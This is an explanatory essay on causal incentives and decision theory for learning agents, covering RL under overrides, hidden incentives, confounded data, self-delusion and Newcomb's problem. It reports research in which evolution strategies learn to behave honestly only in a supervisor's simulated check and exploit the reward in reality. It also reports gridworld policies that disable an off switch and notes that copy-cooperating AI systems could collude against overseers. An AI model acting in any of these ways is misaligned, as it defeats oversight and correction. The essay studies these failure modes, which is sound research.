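Their discovery procedure finds terminal arrows into both M(A) and M(Q), so the correct diagram has two agents with different utilities. The criterion applies to a single agent. Applying it to each part separately would not help, because the actor's path to Y also bypasses the state. The two parts influence the reward together, and Kenton and colleagues say an incentive concept for several agents would need to capture this joint influence.

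A coarser diagram gives the right answer more easily. It omits the critic and treats the whole system as one agent that chooses A, with R as its utility. The path from A through S to R then shows the incentive. The misleading diagram was more detailed but divided the system in the wrong place.

### When someone overrides the actions

A modeller can also draw a correct diagram of the world and still mispredict the policy, because the learning algorithm may optimise the policy for a different causal structure. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows this for agents whose actions someone may override, such as a robot whose supervisor blocks dangerous moves.

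The model extends a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the program's policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s).

Three of the four algorithms they compare keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward once action a has been executed in state s. Each update moves an entry towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of what the next state is worth. The algorithms differ in how they make that estimate:

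- Q-learning takes the highest value in the table for the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa takes the value of an action drawn from the policy, even if an override prevents that action.
- Empirical Sarsa takes the value of the action actually executed next.

The remaining method, evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that maximising total reward, as evolution strategies aim to do, gives the best policy for the real environment, including overrides. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. The convergence proofs require the program to keep executing every action in every state, and the Sarsa variants must also come to choose the action with the highest value. Empirical Sarsa's equations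 may have no solution, so its proof needs a further condition.

Suppose the ice in the mouse example becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it chose three times out of four, while the cheese is still usually on the right. A mouse that compares whole rules learns that "go left" finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that learns like Q-learning, treating its final position as the executed action, records a value of 0.9 for being on the right and 0.1 for being on the left. It therefore chooses right and finds the cheese 30 per cent of the time. It has learned the correct value of each position, but it ignores the arrow from choice to position when it chooses.

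Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment where a program chooses between a simulated task and a real one, with a 10 per cent chance of getting the other task. In either task it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Whenever the program gets the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program gets a reward of −3.

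All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that the rules imply for it:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

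A policy that chose the real task and always worked honestly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing a policy that behaves well only in simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see what is wrong.

The experiments also used two small grid mazes. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the program unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the program can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves are random. The policies learned by Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those learned by Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer who wants good behaviour in both mazes can record the moves the program chooses after drinking as its actions, so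 that the randomness counts as part of the environment.

Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original mazes, had suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about the policy it is following but ends up behaving the same way as Q-learning.

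These results also show a limit of the discovery procedure. For overridden actions, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the mechanism of the executed action to the decision rule, because a program that ignored overrides would usually do worse than it could. This arrow is correct for an agent that chooses optimally, as they assume, but Q-learning does not meet that assumption. The mouse that learns like Q-learning would even fail the second test for a terminal arrow. If its position became random, it would still learn which side was better and choose that side, even though its choice had no effect. The procedure would then label its choice a chance variable, although the mouse is learning from rewards.

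### A second training loop

Changing the training process can also change which of a policy's effects influence its training, even if the task and the measure of success stay the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a learning program changing the distribution of its own inputs, as when a news recommender drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

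They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to exploit it given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, a recommender trained to predict only the next click may never learn to change its audience, even though a more predictable audience would improve its accuracy.

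One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating gives 0 per round, and always defecting gives −0.5. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary training almost always led to defection. Population-based training adds an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still maximising its immediate reward, but the outer loop selected learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A decision node for the inner loop would stand for choosing one action for its immediate reward,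 while a decision node for the outer loop would stand for selecting a policy for its performance over time.

Cooperation appeared even when replacement took place after every round, so a longer time horizon could not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggested that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a high current reward. To test whether this kind of correlation could be enough to produce cooperation, they ran Q-learning without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. It had learned from a correlation between action and reward as if the action caused the reward, a problem discussed in the next section.

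They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The additional shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

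The researchers built the feedback from articles to users into the simulation, so it cannot show how strong such effects are on real platforms, but it does show that an outer loop can increase them. They proposed moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it does not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests, although with ten learners and replacement after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in the news simulation.

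### When a graph shows the incentives

Kenton and colleagues' condition for reading incentives off a graph is that only decisions may have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms. The recommender breaks this condition. The one-agent drawing of the actor and critic also breaks it, because it treats the actor as a chance variable although M(A) responds to M(Q). The task with the simulated check breaks it too, because the supervisor's overrides depend on the program's whole policy.

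The maze with the off switch appears to meet the condition, since its interruptions do not depend on the policy. But some algorithms produced policies that disable the switch and others did not, so the analyst also needs evidence that training optimises the graph she has drawn. In the news simulation, the outer loop changed neither the users' reactions nor the measure of accuracy, so a graph of only those two would have been the same with or without the outer loop.

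The most direct evidence comes from changing a mechanism, training the system again and comparing the two policies. This is practical for a mouse in a maze, but retraining a large model to test each arrow would be very expensive, so the analyst has to rely mainly on knowledge of how the engineers built and trained it. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of the causal relationships follow directly from those design choices. They also warn that the graph alone cannot show how strong an incentive is compared with others.

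## Does an agent that learns from data learn what its actions cause?

Suppose the clinic hands its decisions to a program that learns from the 1,000 past records, which list treatment and recovery but not severity. The program takes whichever action has the higher recovery rate so far. Treated patients recovered at a rate of 0.54 and untreated patients at 0.75, so it treats nobody.

Under this policy, 55 per cent of patients recover. Each new batch of records pulls the program's estimated recovery rate for untreated patients down from 0.75 towards 0.55, which is still above 0.54. The program therefore goes on treating nobody, so it gets no data to correct its estimate for treated patients from 0.54 to the true rate of 0.70. It could start treating patients by chance, if so many untreated patients stayed ill that its estimate for them fell below 0.54. If the program averages the new records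 with the old ones, the chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 5,000. A program that used only its last 100 untreated patients would start treating much sooner, because small samples vary more.

The doctors' patients recovered at an overall rate of 64.5 per cent, so recovery fell by almost ten points when the program took over. If the mix of patients has stayed the same, the program is doing worse than the doctors did. The program does not detect this because it compares actions with each other and never compares its policy with the doctors'.

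Random exploration solves this problem. If the program treats one patient in ten, chosen at random, severe and mild cases are equally likely to be picked, and 70 per cent of the treated patients recover. The program will usually detect the advantage of treatment within a few hundred patients if it keeps these results separate from the doctors' records, but needs about 2,250 if it averages them together. The selection must not depend on severity. If the program explored by treating patients whenever a doctor insisted, it would again treat mostly severe cases, and about 54 per cent of its treated patients would recover.

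| Source of the data | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' past choices | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The program's random exploration | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| The program's settled policy | no data | 0.55 |

Recording severity also makes it possible to estimate the effect of treatment without an experiment. The records contain 225 severe patients who recovered after treatment. The doctors treated 90 per cent of severe cases, so if they had treated all of them, about 225 / 0.9 = 250 would have recovered. They treated 10 per cent of mild cases, and 45 of those treated patients recovered, so treating every mild case would have led to about 45 / 0.1 = 450 recoveries. Treating everyone would therefore have led to about 700 recoveries in 1,000 patients. The same calculation for treating no one gives 15 / 0.1 + 360 / 0.9 = 550. Statisticians call this method inverse probability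 weighting.

### When other people's records are enough

In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish learning by doing from learning by seeing, which uses records of someone else's choices. Learning by seeing works if the records contain "no unmeasured confounder", meaning that the learner observes everything that influenced those choices except independent noise. This is the condition that makes conditioning agree with intervening, applied to whoever made the earlier choices.

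Weighting then extends to sequences of decisions. To estimate how a new policy π would do, the learner multiplies the outcome of each recorded sequence by

π(x₁ | s₁) / P(x₁ | history) × … × π(xₙ | sₙ) / P(xₙ | history)

where P is the probability with which the earlier decision maker took each action. Every P must be above zero, and small values cause trouble in practice. If the doctors gave a drug with probability 0.1 at each of three visits, a patient who got it all three times counts as 1,000 patients, and the estimate may depend on a handful of people.

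When a hidden variable influences both choice and outcome, the method can fail badly. In one example, a gambling machine has a true average reward of 0.4, but the records make it appear to pay nothing. The other standard method, which works backwards from the last decision, gives the same wrong answer because the two methods are algebraically equivalent. The bias can also make an action look better than it is. For example, a new drug will seem too effective if physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with access to good health care.

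Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process in which hidden causes are possible, another process would produce exactly the same records even though its actions have different effects. A learner that has only the records, however many it has, cannot tell which process it is in. It also needs to know something about how the earlier decision maker chose actions.

Conversely, two processes can respond identically to every intervention and still produce different data when no one intervenes, so an agent could know exactly what each action does and be unable to predict what others will choose.

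### What an agent's own choices add

An agent that follows its own policy knows what went into each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that its records therefore satisfy the no-confounder condition, even in an environment where other agents' records do not. This rules out hidden confounders, but the records still contain no outcomes for actions the policy never takes. For example, the program that treats nobody has good evidence about what happens to untreated patients but none of its own about the effects of treatment.

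Exploring has a price, because some patients get the worse option. Suppose the clinic expects T patients, assigns treatment to the first N by coin toss, and then commits to the option that did better. If the recovery rates differ by Δ, the expected number of recoveries lost is at most

NΔ/2 + TΔ × exp(−NΔ²/8)

The first term is the number of recoveries lost during the trial, and the second accounts for those that may be lost afterwards if the trial leads to the wrong choice. With 10,000 patients and Δ = 0.15, the bound is lowest, at roughly 134 lost recoveries, when the trial includes about 1,430 patients. A program caught in the trap would lose 1,500 recoveries.

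The clinic would have to know Δ to pick the best length for the trial, but upper confidence bound algorithms don't need it. They calculate an upper limit on how good each option could plausibly be and choose the option with the highest limit. Fewer trials leave more uncertainty, which raises an option's limit. Such an algorithm could recover even if it started from the doctors' misleading records. With 500 treated patients on record, a standard 95 per cent upper limit for treatment is about 0.595. After roughly 3,500 more untreated patients, the limit for not treating falls below that. The algorithm then chooses treatment, and the new results show that it works better than the records suggested.

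An agent's own records can still mislead it if they leave out something that influenced its choices, such as its own past. This happened when Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning program played the prisoner's dilemma against its previous action. Its reward each round is −0.5, plus 1 if it cooperated in the previous round and minus 0.5 if it cooperates in the current one. Suppose it repeats its last action with probability r. Its average reward is then r − 1 in rounds when it cooperates and 0.5 − r in rounds when it defects. If r is above 0.75, cooperating seems to raise the immediate reward, because the program has usually cooperated in the round before, although cooperating actually lowers that reward.

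If the program tossed a coin each round, r would be one half. Cooperating would then average −0.5 and defecting 0, and the difference would be the true immediate effect. Recording the previous action would also reveal this effect.

### The agent's inclination as evidence

Randomising a choice removes the influence of hidden causes on it, but also discards the information the choice would have given about them. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) show how much this can reduce payoffs. (A bandit is a problem of repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs.) Their example is a casino with two slot machines. Which machine attracts a gambler depends on both whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, though he does not know this. Each machine detects both conditions and pays less to the gamblers it attracts. A sober gambler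 wins with probability 0.10 on the machine that attracts him and 0.50 on the other. For a drunk gambler, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40.

In a casino where half the gamblers are drunk, two machines each pay out 15 per cent of the time when gamblers choose which one to play. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time, the legal minimum. Neither set of data gives any reason to prefer one machine, and standard bandit algorithms did no better than choosing at random. But a gambler who notices which machine attracts him and plays the other one wins 45 per cent of the time.

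The rule that Bareinboim and colleagues propose is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

E(Y if the agent does *a* | the agent was inclined to do *x*)

An influence diagram represents the inclination as a chance node with an information arc into the decision. The hidden causes then affect the choice only through something the agent observes, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same result again.

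With two options, the agent can work out the missing payoff by combining both sets of data. Half the gamblers whom the inspectors send to the first machine were already inclined to play it, and they win 15 per cent of the time. If the others win at rate p, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × p, so p is 0.45. With more options, there are too many unknowns to do this, so the agent must stop just before acting, note what it was about to do, and randomise separately for each inclination.

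The same arithmetic gives the two rates missing from the clinic's records, which are those for patients who got the opposite of what their doctor intended. A random trial gives overall rates of 0.55 without treatment and 0.70 with it, and the doctors meant to treat half the patients. If distributional consistency holds, then 0.55 = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × p and 0.70 = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × q. The rate is therefore p = 35 per cent for untreated patients whose doctors meant to treat them, and q = 86 per cent for treated patients whose doctors meant not to.

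In the version where treatment lowers utility by 0.15, knowing the doctors' intentions helps decide whom to treat. Treating only the patients the doctors would have treated yields a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.55 for treating everyone or nobody and 0.575 with a test for severity. A program that replaced the doctors without recording their opinions would lose the 0.02 gained by using them.

Inclinations are useful only when hidden causes influence them. If a program has never seen the gambler, its own inclinations don't depend on whether he is drunk, although it could take the gambler's inclination as an input. The casino is an extreme case because its owners designed the machines to pay less when gamblers follow their habits.

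### When a model takes its own output as evidence

An inclination is evidence of a hidden fact if that fact helped to cause it. A program that imitates experts can go wrong by treating an action as evidence of a hidden fact when no such fact helped to cause the action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from many recordings of the expert, which do not include what the expert knew.

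The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert reaches for box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Suppose the model now chooses a box itself, by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do, and picks box 1. If it conditions on this action as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1, although the real chance is still one half. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

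A model of the clinic's records would behave similarly. After generating the action "treat", it would assign probability 0.9 to the patient being severely ill and 0.54 to recovery. The correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.70, because nobody examined the patient.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

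P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second drops the factor P(a | θ), which describes how an informed expert would choose. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. An influence diagram used by a decision maker has this property from the start, because it contains no probability for the decision.

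Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss is three times as likely if some other arm is best, so the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were best. A model that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the two factors, 6 × ⅓ = 2, which doubles the odds that arm 3 is best and raises the probability to 0.33 despite the loss.

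The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each rule. Two of the three models that conditioned on their own actions settled on a wrong arm. One of these pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. All three models that treated their actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Six short runs prove little, but the calculation explains the difference.

The remedy depends on knowing the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize is, and the model's certainty would be justified. The difference also disappears if the model observes the hidden fact, or if its observations reveal that fact almost completely.

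### Language models and learned simulators

Writers know things that their text leaves out, and a language model learns to infer those things from the words. In a conversation, some of the earlier words are the model's own. If it treats them as the words of an informed writer, it can take its own guess as evidence that the guess is true. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time someone asks. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure how often real models make the mistake. They expect it to matter little when the user's messages make the unstated facts clear and more when the messages are ambiguous.

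The proposed training method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to that action. The interaction continues from the action the model chose. A model with enough capacity learns to predict the expert without treating its own earlier actions as evidence about the hidden fact.

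Recordings alone are not enough for a model to learn what its actions cause. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. The engineers could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but that expert opened it because the prize was there. Even a library of every possible sequence would have this flaw. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings as an open problem and said that a solution would need assumptions about what the experts might have known.

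They also warn about adding a model's output to its next round of training data. If nobody checks the output against the world, retraining reinforces the model's existing predictions, right or wrong. This resembles the clinic's settled policy, except that the clinic observes whether its patients recover.

Learned simulators, often called world models, predict what will follow a proposed action in a given situation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that feeding actions into a predictive model does not by itself show how the world would respond to an action that nobody took. In their main example, a car turning left across traffic can wait, creep forward or accelerate, and other drivers react differently to each choice.

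Suppose the human drivers in the training data accelerated only after an oncoming driver had waved them through, and the cameras did not record the wave. The recordings would contain few collisions after a driver accelerated, so a simulator trained on them would predict that accelerating is safe. A car that relied on this simulator would pull out in front of drivers who had not waved. Ma and colleagues want developers to state their causal assumptions and support them where possible with controlled experiments or interactive simulation. Their paper is a proposal and does not show how large such errors are in existing simulators.

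### Fitting the wrong graph

So far the learner's mistakes have come from missing variables, missing actions or actions that it mistook for evidence. An agent can also have complete data and interpret them through a wrong causal graph. The economist Ran Spiegler introduced a model of this in 2016, and *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) credits him as the first to represent mistaken causal reasoning with directed acyclic graphs. His agent observes the long-run frequencies of all the variables and fits them to the graph G that she believes in:

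p_G(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁ in G) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ in G)

Every factor on the right is a true frequency. Only the choice of parents can be wrong.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains the idea with an example called the Dieter's Dilemma. Here is a version with invented numbers. Each day a woman is healthy with probability one half, whatever she does. A marker in her blood is normal if she is healthy or has taken a supplement, and otherwise abnormal. So the true graph is

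supplement → marker ← health

She has the second arrow backwards and believes

supplement → marker → health

Suppose she takes the supplement on a fraction α of days. The marker is normal on all her healthy days and on a fraction α of her ill days, so on days with a normal marker she is healthy with probability 1 / (1 + α). On days with an abnormal marker she is always ill. The supplement raises the probability of a normal marker from 0.5 to 1. Putting these together along her graph, she believes that the supplement raises her chance of being healthy by

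0.5 / (1 + α)

The true effect is zero, and the size of her error depends on how often she takes the supplement. If she never takes it, a normal marker is a reliable sign of health, so she expects a gain of 0.5. If she always takes it, the marker is also normal on days when she is ill, so she expects a gain of only 0.25.

Spiegler needs an equilibrium because the agent gets her beliefs by fitting her graph to data that her own actions help produce. A probability distribution over actions is a *personal equilibrium* if every action she takes with positive probability is best according to those beliefs. Suppose being healthy is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.4. If she never took it, she would expect a gain of 0.5, which is more than the cost, and want to start. If she always took it, she would expect a gain of only 0.25 and want to stop. In equilibrium she takes it on a quarter of days.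 Her expected gain is then 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, which equals the cost, so she is indifferent between taking it and not. At a cost below 0.25 she always takes it, and at a cost above 0.5 she never does.

An agent's beliefs do not always depend on how often she takes each action. For example, they do not when she learns from the clinic's full records, because the policy cancels out. Spiegler gave a general condition under which a modeller can ignore the feedback from behaviour to beliefs. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) studies agents who get the direction of an arrow wrong in a setting where this feedback makes no difference, so it can treat their choice as ordinary maximisation.

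Random exploration solved the problem for the clinic's program, but it does not help the dieter. If she took the supplement by coin toss, she would still expect it to raise her chance of health by a third. Her data contradict this, since she is healthy on half the days with the supplement and half the days without it. She never makes that comparison because she follows her graph and reasons through the marker. *Mental Models of Causal Structure* points out that models of this kind assume people follow their causal beliefs dogmatically.

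Recording more variables does not always fix the problem either. Suppose the dieter compares only days on which her marker was normal. She is healthy on all such days without the supplement but on only half of those with it, so a harmless supplement looks harmful. Holding severity fixed helped in the clinic because treatment did not affect it, but the marker is a "bad control" because both the supplement and her health affect it. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) studies people who draw causal conclusions from different sets of variables and connects their mistakes to bad controls. It also places Spiegler's approach within a broader theory, Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which agents choose the best-fitting belief from a set that may not include the truth.

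### Agents who revise their causal model

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent who assigns a probability to each of several structural causal models. She acts on her current beliefs, observes some of the results and updates her beliefs. If she observes something that is impossible under all her models, she replaces them with others that can explain it.

One example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, many of the snakes escaped, and the number of cobras in the city rose. The governor could not explain the increase with his model, so he learned that the policy was a mistake.

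Their other example is an invented tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises each morning, as their model predicts. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*: the agent's best action, given her beliefs, produces only observations that those beliefs can explain, so she has no reason to revise them or act differently. Halpern and colleagues show that even endless experience need not lead to correct beliefs.

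The clinic's program starts out like the governor. Its first results contradict the 0.75 it expected for untreated patients, so it lowers that figure to 0.55. It is then in the same position as the tribe, because 0.55 fits everything it sees and it never tests its other figure, 0.54. The tribe could find out the truth by skipping the ritual once, but they believe the sun would not rise if they did.

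## What if the world responds to the policy as well as to the action?

The clinic's rule doesn't affect whether its patients fall ill, and the tribe's ritual doesn't affect whether the sun rises. But in some environments, people or machines know how a decision maker tends to choose, and they act on that knowledge before she chooses. If drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, for example, they may cut in front of them more often. Giving way still prevents a collision each time, but the policy of always giving way makes these situations more common.

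### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees $1,000 in a transparent box. An opaque box beside it holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before she chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if he predicts that she will take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty. He has been right in 99 per cent of past cases.

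If the player conditions on her choice, as evidential decision theory requires, her expected winnings are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

If she treats her choice as an intervention, it cannot change what the opaque box contains. Let q be the probability that it holds the million. Her expected winnings are then:

One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

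Taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, so causal decision theory favours it. If she could instead intervene on her decision rule before the predictor studied her, his prediction would match the rule 99 per cent of the time, and her expected winnings would again be $990,000 for "take one box" and $11,000 for "take both".

Each calculation correctly predicts the result of some experiment. In a large group of players, half with each rule, half of the opaque boxes are full. If an experimenter only watches the players, the one-boxers win $990,000 on average and the two-boxers $11,000. If she stops each player at the table and tosses a coin to decide what the player takes, those who take one box win $500,000 on average and those who take both $501,000. If she trains players to follow a randomly chosen rule before the predictor studies them, the averages are again $990,000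 and $11,000.

### The missing arrow

A diagram of the problem needs a decision D, a prediction P and a utility U, with arrows from D and P to U. Connecting D and P is harder. An arrow from P to D would mean that the player sees the prediction before she chooses, but she doesn't. An ordinary influence diagram could have an arrow from D to P, but a causal influence diagram could not, because setting the choice from outside would not change a prediction the predictor has already made. With no arrow, the prediction is independent of the choice, and that independence would not explain why one-boxers are nearly always rich.

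When the world responds to the policy, the causal link starts at the decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws this link as an arrow between mechanism variables, M(D) → M(P). An ordinary influence diagram has no node for the decision rule, so it cannot include this arrow.

The rule is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, much as severity was a common cause of treatment and recovery in the clinic's records. If we already know a player's rule, we learn nothing more about the box from her action. A player whose rule is to take one box, but who takes both in a rare slip, can expect $991,000. So conditioning on an action gives the same answer as intervening on it when the rule is known and fixed, but not when the player is still working out what her rule is.

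The arrow from D to U keeps its causal meaning, since taking the extra box adds $1,000 to whatever else she gets. But the predictor adapts to the rule that leads her to take it, and the diagram leaves out that effect. For the mouse in the maze, fixing its rule had the same effect as overriding its choice because nothing else adapted to the rule.

### Three theories on one graph

MacDermott and colleagues use one mechanised graph to compare evidential and causal decision theory with a newer rival, functional decision theory. Their graphs give the decision a probability distribution, so they are not influence diagrams in the strict sense. The theories differ in what they do with the graph:

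- Evidential decision theory conditions on the action and on what the agent observes: E[U | D=d, observations].
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action and conditions on what the agent observes: E[U | do(D=d), observations].
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule and does not condition on what the agent observes: E[U | do(M(D)=rule)].

In the original problem the agent observes nothing useful, so the last feature makes no difference. It matters in a variant where both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The graph for this variant has an additional information arc from P to D.

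Suppose the player looks and sees the million. Her choice can tell her nothing more about the prediction, because she can see its result. An evidential decision theorist therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes, and so does a causal decision theorist. (A sentence in the paper has the causal decision theorist taking one box here, but the paper's table of results and its formula both imply two.) A functional decision theorist evaluates whole rules as if she had not yet looked:

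Take a full box alone, but take both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Always take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000 behind. MacDermott and colleagues call this way of choosing "updateless", and point out that the agent must both choose a rule instead of an action and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she chose a rule but still treated the million in front of her as given, she would take both boxes.

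The predictor in this variant has to predict how the player would respond to one particular sight. If he tried to predict her action outright, she could ensure he was wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". She would then take both boxes if the million was there and one if it was missing. A graph of that situation contains a cycle, because the prediction affects the decision and the decision determines the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle by having accurate predictions depend on the decision rule.

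### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent with identical source code. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its twin does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. An evidential decision theorist expects the twin to do whatever she does, so she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and she cooperates. A functional decision theorist also cooperates, but this time the fact that she chooses a rule isn't enough to explain why. The explanation also depends on what "intervening on the rule" means.

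A physical intervention on the agent's rule changes what the source code compiles into only on the agent's machine. The twin's rule stays the same, even though the two rules normally match because they come from the same code. A logical intervention changes what the code compiles into everywhere, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. Functional decision theory uses logical interventions. An agent who chose a rule using physical interventions would take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defect against her twin.

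In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares compare this dependence to the one between two calculators. Two working calculators given the same sum must show the same answer, although neither causes the other's display. A correct prediction and the player's action are linked in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of this broader relation, but say that statistical correlation alone does not qualify.

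MacDermott and colleagues sort the possible theories by two questions: whether an agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically, and whether she is updateless. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
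| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

They expect AI systems to face such problems more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. They also warn that systems able to cooperate like the twins might collude against their overseers, which is a risk for safety proposals that rely on AI systems to police one another.

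### Who has the better argument?

According to causal decision theory, the only sensible reason to choose an action is what it causes. The player's choice can't change what is already in the box, so refusing the $1,000 gains her nothing. Critics ask why, in that case, causal decision theorists so rarely win the million. A causal decision theorist can answer that the predictor rewards people for the rules they follow, and that a player facing an empty box never had a million to take. This is a good answer for a player who chooses after the prediction has been made, but it doesn't help an engineer who is deciding which rule to build into an agent that a predictor will later study. By causal decision theory's own standards, the engineer should build an agent that refuses the $1,000.

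Evidential decision theorists can cite their winnings in the original problem, but the same argument counts against them when both boxes are transparent, because they then take both and average $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues note that causal and evidential decision theorists would both accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered in time. Fisher's smoking case is another difficulty for evidential decision theory.

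The functional decision theorist behaves as if she had made the commitment, and she does at least as well as the others in all three problems. Critics can reply that she gives up $1,000 even though she can see the million and it cannot vanish. She has to answer that people who reason this way are the ones who see the million, which is true but is again an argument about rules.

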